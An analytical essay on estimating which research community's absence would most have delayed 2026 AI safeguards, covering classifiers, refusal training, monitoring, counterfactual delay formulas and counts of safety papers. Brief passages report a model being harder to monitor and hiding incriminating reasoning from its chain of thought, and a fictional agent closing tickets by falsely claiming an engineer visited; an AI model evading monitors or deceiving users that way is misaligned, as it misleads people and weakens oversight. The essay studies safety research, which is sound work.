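# Which research community's absence would have most delayed today's AI safeguards? How to estimate it and what funders can do with the answer

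## The communities, the safeguards and the question

Frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time, reach the public with safeguards, which are techniques that make harmful behaviour or misuse less likely or easier to catch. For example, a model may decline to help with a weapon, a smaller model may screen the request before the main one answers, and outside testers may probe the system for weeks before its release. The ideas behind these techniques came from several groups with different motives, and anyone who funds or directs AI safety research has reason to want to know how much each group mattered.

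If the alignment community had never existed, would the models of late 2026 be less well protected, and by how much? This community consists of the researchers and organisations whose stated motive is to keep very capable future AI under human control or in line with human intentions. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers, separate automated systems that hand some requests about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model. Without the alignment community, Fable 5 might have had the same classifiers, the cruder filters of a few years earlier, or no such protection. The same question applies to academic machine-learning safety, the university-centred research on robustness, anomaly detection and behaviour on unfamiliar data.

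### Three groups and their motives

The alignment community began with concern about systems that nobody had built yet. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit founded in 2000, spent years on the mathematics of how a highly capable agent should reason and accept correction, before any model was capable enough to need it. Redwood Research, a younger non-profit, studies how to get useful work out of a model safely even if the model is working against its overseers. METR measures what models can do on their own, and Apollo Research tests them for deception. Other alignment researchers work inside the AI companies. The community is distinctive because its members will spend years on a safeguard that no current customer has asked for, since they expect later systems to need it.

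Academic machine-learning safety grew out of the more ordinary complaint that trained models fail in ways their builders do not expect. A program that reads scans well in one hospital, for example, may read them badly in another. Aleksander Madry's group at MIT trained image classifiers to withstand small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs. In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel published a simple baseline for detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data, and Thomas Dietterich's group at Oregon State University worked on anomaly detection. These researchers publish at the field's ordinary conferences. They want machine learning to be reliable, and many of them would want that even if AI never became much more capable.

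Product teams are the company staff who build safeguards because customers, courts or regulators demand a usable and defensible product. Examples are Anthropic's Safeguards team, Microsoft's AI red team and the staff behind OpenAI's moderation service, which screens text for outside developers. The releases of 2026 show the commercial motive. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that a company may now need to accompany a more intelligent model with tools and updates that answer customers' concerns. Anthropic keeps data from Fable users for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse, which is awkward for businesses that insist on no retention. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that the company is building a version of the monitoring for these businesses that runs on data in their own infrastructure. Regulators also create demand for safeguards.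 Anthropic has a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it engages outside testers under that framework.

These groups overlap. The alignment community is defined by its motive, the academics by their setting, and the product teams by outside pressure, so one person can belong to all three. Hendrycks went from academic work on robustness to founding the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit focused on catastrophic risk. Anthropic sells a product, but its founders left OpenAI in large part over safety, and some of the people who build its safeguards would describe themselves as alignment researchers. Sorting the work by employer would therefore put much of it in the wrong group.

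### What protects a model in late 2026

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association of frontier developers, found that its members typically protect a model with several layers of safeguards. The innermost layer is training. Pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, gives it broad abilities but no built-in safety protocols. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind applied to deep learning in 2017, people compare the model's outputs, and developers turn their preferences into a reward signal for further training. In a newer variant, a second AI system supplies the feedback by judging outputs against written principles. The Frontier Model Forum classes Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment as examples of this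 variant and notes that modern training usually combines the methods.

Fable 5 is an example of this combination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its sibling Mythos 5, a document describing the models' tests and safeguards, reports that the company pays crowd workers to choose between outputs and to test the model adversarially. Anthropic also trains the model towards the values in a written constitution. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter review of the later November card, found no meaningful differences in the section on training.

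The same training produces refusals. Developers write examples in which the model declines a dangerous request, mix them with examples of harmless and helpful answers, and fine-tune on both. Companies choose which requests their models should refuse, and they revise that choice. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, describes a model that refuses a wider range of dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful applications) when the user has already been flagged as potentially high risk. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that OpenAI adjusted what its models refuse again in November for GPT-6.2, after its tests found that the new models were less resistant to attempts to bypass their safeguards.

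Refusal training has a basic limitation, which is that it changes how a model responds and leaves its underlying abilities in place. That is the main reason for adding protections outside the model, and Fable 5's classifiers are the clearest current example. Fable and Mythos are one model with one set of weights. Vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, while everyone else gets Fable, with classifiers around it. Some classifiers for chemical and biological weapons were already standard on Anthropic's recent models. The new ones respond to four kinds of request:

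- cybersecurity;
- biology and chemistry;
- distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs;
- work that would speed up the development of rival frontier models.

At launch, when one of the new classifiers flagged a request, Anthropic's apps sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user which model had answered. Fable's API instead blocked the request and gave the developer a reason, unless the developer had turned on the fallback.

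This arrangement caused many false alarms. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, and said so. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that by August the company had rewritten the rules for what the biology classifier should catch, taken comments from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data generated from the revised rules. Biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People asking about lab results or symptoms now mostly get Fable's own answer, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

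Later releases kept the design but changed how widely it applies. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false alarms on cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, and the company lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. Three weeks later, it also applied the expanded biology safeguards to Claude Opus 5.5, according to that model's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5.2, the current version, sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5.

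Classifiers of this kind mostly judge a request or an answer. Monitoring covers a longer stretch of a model's work, including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of monitoring applied to its own staff's use of its models. Probes read the activations, the numbers that the network computes internally. A reviewing model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation form the next layers, and people respond at the end. OpenAI has also extended monitoring to outside customers. It covers every use of Astra in which the model operates tools, and the company says this takes significant computing power. This safeguard may be weakening somewhat. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information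 in its chain of thought.

Testing before release determines how many of the other safeguards a model needs. In Anthropic's chemistry trial of Mythos 5, seven chemists with doctorates could use the model and three had only the internet. The model gave significantly more help than the internet alone. Results like this led Anthropic to treat Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and therefore to require real-time classifiers and access controls. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations itself, but METR tested the model's capacity for AI research and the Center for AI Safety contributed to an evaluation of virology knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment evaluations by Apollo Research and by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before its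 own staff can use it.

### Priority, effort and absence

All three groups contributed to the work these documents describe. METR and Apollo Research ran tests, academics have long studied robustness to hostile inputs, and retraining the biology classifier was ordinary product work. But we can't tell from this what would have happened if one of the groups had been absent. Someone else might have done the same job a month later, or no one might have done it.

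A counterfactual is what would have happened if one stated thing had been different. Developers use counterfactuals to assess their own decisions. Anthropic argued in August that if it had held Fable 5 back until the biology classifier was more precise, general access would have come weeks or months later. OpenAI concluded from retrospective testing that its production safeguards would have prevented an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Each claim concerns a single decision or event, and OpenAI could test its claim afterward. Nobody can rerun the past 25 years without a research community, so any estimate of how long its absence would have delayed safeguards has to rest on indirect evidence and will have a wide range.

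Arguments about credit for AI safety often run together three questions that need separate answers:

- **Priority:** who had the idea first?
- **Effort:** who did most of the work?
- **Counterfactual importance:** whose absence would have mattered most?

Publication dates usually show roughly who was first, and staff numbers and budgets give a fair idea of effort. There is no such record of a community's counterfactual importance, because it depends on what other people would have done without that community.

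An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. In a blog post that almost nobody reads, Ada describes a classifier that would stop a model from helping people forge medical prescriptions. Three years later, forty engineers at an AI company, none of whom has seen the post, have the same idea and spend two years building the classifier. They can train it only because Chidi, a pharmacist, has spent six months collecting 20,000 real forgeries from archives that hardly anyone else may enter.

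Ada had the idea first, and the engineers did most of the work, about 80 person-years against Chidi's half-year. Without Ada, nothing would have changed, because the engineers never read the post. Without the engineers, a rival company already working from Chidi's collection would have shipped an equally good classifier five months later. Without Chidi, both companies would have waited three years until someone else got permission to use the archives. A funder who could pay for only one of the three, and who wanted the classifier in use as early as possible, should therefore have paid Chidi.

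## Defining the absence and the delay: speedup versus enablement

The three-year wait in that invented case assumes that Chidi was not there at all. If Chidi still worked as a pharmacist but had no interest in AI, engineers short of data might have found Chidi within a year and paid for the six-month collection, cutting the delay to about eighteen months. If Chidi had the interest but no grant, and collected the forgeries at weekends over eighteen months instead of six, the delay would be one year. The estimate for the same person and safeguard therefore ranges from one year to three, depending on how we define the absence.

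### Three ways to remove a community

A whole community can be absent in the same ways: its people are gone, its people are there but lack the motive to do the work, or only its funding is missing.

Vanishing is the easiest to define, and there is a large natural experiment on it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose stars had lived. The dead scientists' former collaborators published 20.7% less in the affected subfields. Everyone else published 8.6% more, and five years after a death this increase offset the whole loss. The newcomers came mainly from other fields, and their papers were unusually likely to be highly cited.

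These deaths removed much less than the absence of a whole community would, so they don't show that communities hardly matter. Each subfield lost one person and kept that person's papers, students and collaborators. If the alignment community had never existed, it would have left none of these behind. The newcomers also drew on a different literature and took their subfields in new directions, so a subfield could publish as many papers as before without ever reaching the result its star had been working towards. Azoulay and colleagues advise against applying their findings to sciences that are organised differently.

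Imagining that the researchers vanished also removes too much. Most alignment researchers would have had other careers, many probably in machine learning. Some might have come across safeguards in the course of ordinary work, while others might have made models more capable sooner. This is a reason to keep the people in the counterfactual and remove only their motive, an approach that suits the alignment community especially well because its motive defines it.

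But not all of them would have been ready to switch when customers began asking for safeguards. Hill, Yin and colleagues studied millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new research falls steeply the further researchers move from their earlier work. Someone who switches to safeguards late therefore contributes less, at least at first, than someone who has worked on them for years. This is slightly at odds with the study of deaths, in which newcomers' work was highly cited. One possible explanation is that the few outsiders who enter a field after a death already have a good idea to bring.

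One advantage of removing only the funding is that a funder can do it. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* summarises a study of this kind on the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of American medical research. Clancy and three co-authors took grants from 1980 to 2007 and used the reviewers' scores to identify the bottom 40%, which a smaller budget would have eliminated. They then looked for links between these grants and drugs approved this century.

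The results depend heavily on what counts as a link. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* reports that 51.4% of the 557 drugs had a patent citing at least one study from the at-risk group. For 11.7% of the drugs, at-risk research made up at least a quarter of the citations. Only 14 drugs, or 2.5%, had patents with a direct link to an at-risk grant. None of these percentages is an estimate of how many drugs would have been lost, because a patent may cite a paper for many reasons and the company might have managed without it. The cut also falls on the lowest-ranked grants, whereas cutting off a small community entirely would remove its best projects too and probably do more damage per dollar.

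For comparing communities, I would expect the motive to be the fairest thing to remove— 

because each of the three groups has one. Alignment researchers take ordinary jobs in machine learning. Academics keep their posts but work on accuracy instead of robustness. Product staff stay at their companies, but no customer, court or regulator asks them for safeguards. A funder deciding on a grant should remove only the money. Whichever removal an estimator picks, it has to be the same for every community, because making one group's people vanish while merely cutting another's budget would inflate the first group's importance.

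Some people belong to two communities. It is unclear, for example, whether Dan Hendrycks's work belongs to alignment or to academic safety. The estimator can run the comparison twice, counting his work as alignment in one run and as academic safety in the other, and removing it only when the community it is assigned to is absent. If the same community ranks first both times, the classification doesn't change the answer. If a different community ranks first in each run, the answer depends on the people the two communities share, and the estimator should publish both figures.

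### A world without the early advocates

A piece of fiction posted to a forum in 2025 imagines close to the most extreme removal possible. In its world, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, never talks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind or Sam Altman of OpenAI. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell never worry about AI, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist.

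There are historical grounds for removing the companies from the counterfactual along with the advocates. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, reports that Yudkowsky inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped connect the company with the investor Peter Thiel. *Book Review*, a newsletter piece on *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's history of DeepMind, reports that Shane Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit, a convention for people who expected transformative AI, and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced them both to Thiel, who invested.

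In the story, deep learning still takes off, but more slowly, at Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories. By 2021 cloud providers are selling crude language models as infrastructure. Nobody budgets for safeguards, and few developers want to train models on human preferences, because it is expensive and a compliance department can add a blacklist later. In 2025 a telecom company's customer-service agent learns to close tickets by telling people that an engineer has already visited. The company apologises, and vendors sell monitoring dashboards. A year later a few laboratories start to fund research on making objectives robust, because misbehaving models cost them money. Models reach the scale of GPT-4 in 2026, about three years late, and progress then speeds up because the investment comes when hardware is already much better. By 2028 AI has mostly caught up with the fast timelines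 forecast in the real world, but most safeguards are still patches added after the fact.

The writer says this is a story, not evidence. One commenter expected a world much more like ours. The commenter's leading guess was that without Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and with no direct replacement, AI would have been perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025, with different people in charge and less attention to alignment. Thinking machines were already common in philosophy courses and science fiction, Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil were predicting when computers would match people. Yudkowsky's introductions sped up deals that founders and investors would have made in some other combination.

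The writer replied that this treats technology as predetermined. If Microsoft and Facebook had led the field with the goals they had at the time, they might not have focused on language models. The writer argued that solar power languished for a couple of decades without excitement and market pressure. The writer also pointed to founder effects, the lasting influence of a company's first leaders on what it does, and said that firms that began with safety in mind have behaved very differently from those that did not.

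The commenter is more convincing that someone would have built large language models anyway, because so many people had the ingredients. The founder-effects argument is stronger for safeguards, and even the commenter expected that there would have been less alignment work. A company can profit from a capable model regardless of who first predicted it, but how much it spends on protecting that model depends more on who runs the company.

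### Delay by the calendar and delay against capability

Both sides of that exchange agree that removing the advocates would have slowed AI itself, but they disagree about how much. Two participants in a separate forum discussion were further apart. One had assumed that the community around Yudkowsky brought advanced AI forward by 10 to 40 years, while the other put the chance of a speedup of more than a decade at about 3%.

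A safeguard that arrives three years late does little harm if the models that need it are also three years late. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, makes the general point that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. What often matters is whether one thing comes before another, such as a defence before the weapon it is meant to stop. The useful measure is therefore the delay relative to capability:

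relative delay = delay of the safeguard − delay of the models that need it

Suppose a safeguard came into use in 2022, a year before the first model that needed it. Without some community, the safeguard would have come in 2025 and the model in 2024. The safeguard's calendar delay is three years, but its relative delay is two, because the model is also delayed by one. The model would have gone without the safeguard for its first year. If the community's absence had instead held back AI by five years, the model would have come in 2028, three years after the safeguard rather than one, and the absence would have left more time to prepare for it.

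That last result needs some caution because the two delays are not independent. Researchers can rarely test a safeguard properly before there are models to test it on, and companies seldom pay for one before something has gone wrong, so slower AI would tend to delay safeguards too. The gap between the two delays can also change over time. In the forum story, AI starts late and then catches up, which leaves safeguard developers fewer months between model generations than they had in reality.

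The distinction hardly matters for small removals. Removing a few university groups that work on anomaly detection would probably not have changed the date of any frontier model, so calendar delay is a good enough measure. The distinction matters most for the alignment community, because its members helped start the companies that build the models.

### Which event to date

Anyone estimating the delay also has to decide which event would have been delayed. A safeguard begins as an idea, becomes a method that works in an experiment, and then comes into routine use on frontier models. A community may have brought one of these stages forward by years without affecting when another happened.

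Gregor Mendel's work on heredity is the standard example. Mendel published his laws in 1866, but almost nobody took them up until other scientists rediscovered them in 1900. A reply to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a forum discussion of discoveries that nobody else was close to making, concludes that Mendel got credit for being first but may have had little counterfactual impact. He was 34 years ahead in having the idea, but he may have brought forward its use by other biologists by close to zero years.

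Routine use is the right event for judging safeguards, since an unused method protects nobody. It is also the easiest to date, because companies announce what they ship. The earlier stages still help explain a delay. Suppose a community's absence would have set an idea back by two years, but for three years after the idea actually appeared, companies lacked the computing power to use it. The late idea would still have been ready in time, so routine use would not have been delayed.

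The replacement also has to be equally good. In the forum story, companies get a safeguard, a list of forbidden words, at about the time they might otherwise have been training models on human preferences. Counting the list as an equivalent safeguard would make the delay almost zero.

### Speedup, enablement and the deadline

*Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* opens with the argument that a discovery has little counterfactual impact if someone else would have made it shortly afterwards. Whether a delay is short enough to ignore depends on when people need the result. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the last chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a discovery as moving the arrival of information to an earlier date. The date matters a great deal for AI safety, but little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy.

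A community's contribution to a safeguard was a speedup if others would have produced the safeguard before a given deadline without it, and enablement if they would not have. Since nobody knows what others would have done, an estimate gives a probability of each.

The calculation uses the rediscovery rate h, which is the chance per year that someone else produces the missing idea or method. It also uses D, the number of years the safeguard is needed, counted from the date it actually came into use. After D years, the harm has happened or newer models need a different safeguard. For simplicity, we assume that rediscovery happens at the end of the first year at the earliest and that the safeguard is then used immediately.

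The chance that nobody has found the safeguard after one year is 1 − h. After two years it is (1 − h) × (1 − h), and so on, which gives:

chance that it is still missing at the end = (1 − h)^D

The expected number of years without it is a sum over the years of need. The first year is always lost, because of the convention about timing. The second is lost if nobody succeeded in the first, which has probability 1 − h. The third is lost if nobody succeeded in the first two. Adding these up gives:

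expected years without it = 1 + (1 − h) + (1 − h)^2 + … + (1 − h)^(D−1)

Suppose the need lasts three years. If h is 60%, the chance that the safeguard is still missing at the end is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%, and the expected loss is 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 = 1.56 years. This is mostly a speedup. If h is 10%, the chance that it is still missing rises to 73% and the expected loss to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 years, which is mostly enablement. The table adds a middle rate and a longer need. All the rates are illustrative, and real ones have to come from evidence on how often researchers duplicate each other's work.

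| Rediscovery rate per year | Still missing after 3 years | Expected years lost out of 3 | Still missing after 10 years | Expected years lost out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | 1.56 | under 0.1% | 1.67 |
| 30% | 34% | 2.19 | 3% | 3.24 |
| 10% | 73% | 2.71 | 35% | 6.51 |

The same contribution can be enablement under a short deadline and a speedup under a long one. At a rate of 10%, others would probably have missed a three-year deadline but met a ten-year one. Yet the community saves more years under the ten-year deadline, 6.51 against 2.71, because there are more years to save. A funder who looked only at the chance of enablement would overlook this.

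The timing convention matters most when rediscovery is fast. If a successful rival is equally likely to finish at any point in the year, rather than at the end, the expected loss over three years falls from 1.56 to 1.09 years at an annual rediscovery rate of 60%, but only from 2.71 to 2.57 years at 10%. The convention therefore makes easily replaced work look somewhat more valuable than it is.

A constant rate is also a simplification, because interest in a safeguard usually grows as models improve. The rate might be 10% in the first year, 30% in the second and 60% in the third. The chance that the safeguard is still missing after three years is then 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4, or about 25%, and the expected loss over those years is 1 + 0.9 + 0.63 = 2.53 years. Most of that loss comes in the first two years, while interest is still low.

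Someone unsure of the rate should run the calculation for each plausible value and average the results. If 10% and 60% seem equally likely, the chance that the safeguard is still missing after three years is 73% at the first rate and 6% at the second, which averages to about 40%. Averaging the rates first, to 35%, would give only 27%, which understates the risk because it leaves out the possibility that nobody else was close.

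### What a head start is worth

A contribution can be important even if its chance of enablement is low. Even at a rate of 60%, users go without the safeguard for more than a year on average. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, has said that doing things sooner matters. A head start can also have effects that outlast it, because later work builds on the first result and early choices can fix the form a method takes.

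The sequencing of the human genome provides evidence on how a temporary restriction affects later work. Between 2001 and 2003, the company Celera charged fees and required licences for commercial use of genes it had sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did. Everyone knew that these genes would be free to use by 2003. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, found that the restriction still reduced later research and product development on the affected genes by 20% to 30%. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications each, against 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year, and about 3% of them were used in a diagnostic test, against 5.4%.

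Celera's genes might have been less interesting, so Williams also tested whether research on a gene increased once the restriction ended, and whether genes that Celera held for longer fared worse. These tests gave effects of about the same size. A restriction of at most two years left a gap that was still visible six years after it ended. Some of the missing research may have moved to unrestricted genes instead of disappearing. Researchers who lack one safeguard may likewise build on another, so the loss from a missing safeguard might be smaller than this gap suggests.

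A head start can determine which design of a technology prevails. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the dominance of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy, which adopted and developed them early for submarines. The design had a long lead when a civilian market appeared and was entrenched by the time its rivals were ready, although Cowan describes it as inferior to other technologies. Similarly, a community that develops a safeguard first may determine what everyone uses for decades, for better or worse, even if others were only a year behind.

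Chatbots may have had a similar history. Anthropic describes today's AI assistants as language models that write the "Assistant" side of a dialogue with a user, and considers that character's traits key to how the assistant behaves. Anthropic researchers published a proposal for such a character in 2021, and much of the training that makes models safer still works by shaping it. But others had the idea too. Players of the text game AI Dungeon could write their own scenarios from December 2019, and a popular one was a conversation with a friendly and very helpful AI. Being first determines a method's form only if the next group would have chosen a different one, which may well not be true here.

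## What counts of researchers and papers can and cannot show

The rediscovery rate depends partly on how many other people could have done the work, so counting them is a natural place to start. It is also easy, because conference proceedings and staff pages are public. But estimating delay requires converting the headcount into an estimate of useful work, and the best-known attempt to do this depends heavily on one guess.

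### A headcount from 2020

In the late 2010s, people who argued for funding alignment research often pointed out that hardly anyone did it. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on making AI safe. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Leech (2020) objected that such figures left out academics whose ordinary work happened to help.

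Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, counted as dedicated the people at organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and independent researchers. Perhaps a third of this work took place at universities, and Leech kept it in the dedicated total to avoid counting it twice. The other group was academic computer scientists working on AI, whom Leech put at 84,000 to 103,000. Most of them did nothing relevant to safety, so the model filters them with four fractions:

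- **C** is the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable.
- **S** is the share that aims at short-term safety, meaning the safety of existing systems.
- **CS** is the share of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety.
- **SL** is the share of short-term safety work that also helps long-term safety, meaning the control of far more advanced AI.

The safety-relevant share of the field, SR, is then:

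SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

The first term covers work such as making a vision system robust to noise, which makes the system safer even though a researcher may do it to improve performance. Some of that work will carry over to advanced AI. The second term covers work intended from the start to improve short-term safety.

Suppose C is 0.9, S is 0.05, CS is 0.05 and SL is 0.1, in a field of 90,000 people. These inputs are illustrations, not Leech's. The first term is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0045 and the second is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Their sum is 0.0095 of the field, or 855 researchers.

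Leech then assumed that this work was 80% less effective per unit than work aimed directly at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of 171 dedicated researchers. If the dedicated community had 100 people, academics did 63% of the useful work. Leech concluded more cautiously that the academic contribution was at least of the same order as the dedicated one.

SL appears in both terms, so halving it halves the result. Leech accepted that it could be close to zero if short-term and long-term safety were different kinds of problem. For safeguards on current models, however, SL doesn't belong in the formula, because we want to count help with existing systems. Without it, the same inputs give 8,550 researchers. Many of them would have been working on robots or medical images, which have little to do with language models, so we would probably have to replace SL with a larger discount.

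### The discount decides the answer

Buck Shlegeris, who later co-founded Redwood Research, replied that the dedicated community did something like 70% of the work, weighted by value. If 100 dedicated researchers did 70%, the 855 academics did the other 30%, which equals the work of about 43 dedicated researchers. Each academic then contributed on average about 5% as much as a dedicated researcher, which implies a discount of about 95%.

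Another commenter was unsure how much less useful research becomes when the researcher has never heard of the larger problem. They thought the loss might be only 10%, but would not have been very surprised by 98%. The table applies each of these discounts to the same 855 academics and 100 dedicated researchers.

| Discount on academic work | Academics' work, in dedicated researchers | Dedicated community's share of the total |
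|---|---|---|
| 10% | 770 | 12% |
| 80% | 171 | 37% |
| 95% | 43 | 70% |
| 98% | 17 | 85% |

The headcount is the same in every row. Whether the dedicated community is a minor contributor or the main one depends entirely on a judgement about how much it matters that researchers deliberately work on a problem, and nobody in the exchange had measured that.

Some evidence supported a steep discount. Leech had listed nine academic contributions from about two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from how they behave. But he thought two pieces of work from the dedicated community in 2019 alone were more significant than these. Shlegeris pointed out that this fitted poorly with the model's assumptions about the two groups' productivity. Leech answered that the nine were only the ones that had come to mind, agreed that value was a better measure than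 headcount, and later concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound."

Shlegeris still gave Leech around a 30% chance of being roughly right. They disagreed about whether the core problems of alignment need people who are deliberately trying to solve them. That need seems plausible for controlling systems that nobody has built, but less so for a classifier that must withstand hostile inputs, since academics had been working on hostile inputs for years. I would therefore not apply the 95% unchanged to today's safeguards.

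Even the count of dedicated researchers is unreliable for the early years, which an estimator needs to judge a safeguard that began in, say, 2017. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that the technical field had about 600 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. But it assigns each organisation its 2025 staff count for every year since its founding, so it includes 30 safety researchers at DeepMind from 2010, when the company began. A reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field that year, and the analyst agreed that the model's figure of about 50 was too high. Another reader suspected that the 2025 total was an undercount of 50% to 100%, because each update added people who had already been working on safety for years.

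### Eight years of conference papers

Papers are better evidence about the past because they are dated. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to place it in one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

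| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

A second pass searched the full texts for safety organisations and funders on a prepared list. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with retrievable text did (about 16%). The 2019 percentage means little because one paper more or less would move it by 11 points. The absolute numbers are more informative. Papers with a link rose from 5 to 150, and papers without one rose from 4 to 804.

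This growth is evidence that the dedicated community is easier to replace now than it was in 2019. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because some of the newcomers may be working on problems that the community's members posed, with methods that its members published. A count of papers can't separate these people from those who would have entered the field anyway. The growth also came late. In 2017, when the first work on RLHF for deep learning appeared, very few outsiders were available to do it instead.

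The count leaves out blog posts, preprints, workshop papers and company reports, which make up a large part of safety research. It also misses unlisted organisations and mentors thanked only in an appendix. The analysts estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. The rule for assigning credit affects the count more than the missed affiliations do. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers but had at least one author on 107.

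These gaps affect some communities more than others. Alignment researchers often publish on forums and blogs, so conference counts understate their work more than academics' work. Counts of companies' own publications are also incomplete. Finke (2026), in *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, had a language model sort the titles of 86 Anthropic posts, 59 OpenAI posts and 233 DeepMind papers, and found a falling share of safety work at Anthropic. A commenter pointed out that the count had missed Anthropic's alignment blog, where much of that work appears. Another added that the companies publish little of their research on making frontier models more capable, so outsiders can't calculate what fraction of the total is on safety. Product teams are probably the hardest group to count, because they can deploy a safeguard without anyone writing a paper about it.

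### What the count includes

The growth also appears with other methods. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Estimates of the amount of safety research depend on the definition used. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an analysis by ETO, a research-data project at Georgetown University, tried to include all research commonly linked to AI safety and found about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The three conferences in the table above have 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023. Most of the difference between the two counts comes from ETO's far larger collection of articles, but the definitions also differ.

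The definition of safety matters particularly when comparing communities. Silva deliberately used a narrow definition, modelled on frontier developers' safety frameworks, and put the robustness of specialised vision models, the kind of work Aleksander Madry's group did, in a separate class for reliability. Using Silva's safety papers to measure academic machine-learning safety would therefore leave out some of that community's best-known research.

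Classifiers can also give different results from the same definition. Silva ran a second language model on a sample, and the two models agreed on whether to keep a paper for closer reading in 98% of cases. They agreed on whether safety was a main goal or a side note in only 85%. Most papers were classed as having safety as a main goal, so much of that 85% agreement could have come from chance. Corrected for chance, the agreement score was 0.46, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

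### Neighbours who rarely work together

If safety researchers had been absent, AI ethics researchers might have seemed the obvious replacements. They study harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and in Silva's data they published more papers than safety researchers every year until 2025. Whether they would have taken up the safety work depends partly on how close the two fields are.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the overlap between the two fields using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 216 keywords, used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, and labelled each remaining paper by whether its keywords came from safety, ethics or both. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, mixed the two. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed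 within one field. A chain of at most five co-author links connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

Roytburg and Miller also stress that the links between the fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics. But the figure is still 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general. The 83.1% figure also makes the division look sharper than it is, since 51% of the repeat authors used keywords from both fields.

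There is also little sign that safety and ethics researchers who don't write papers together read each other's work. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) had a language model judge the full texts of more than 3,500 papers and found that 95.4% did not engage substantively with the other field. About 60% of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers never referred to it.

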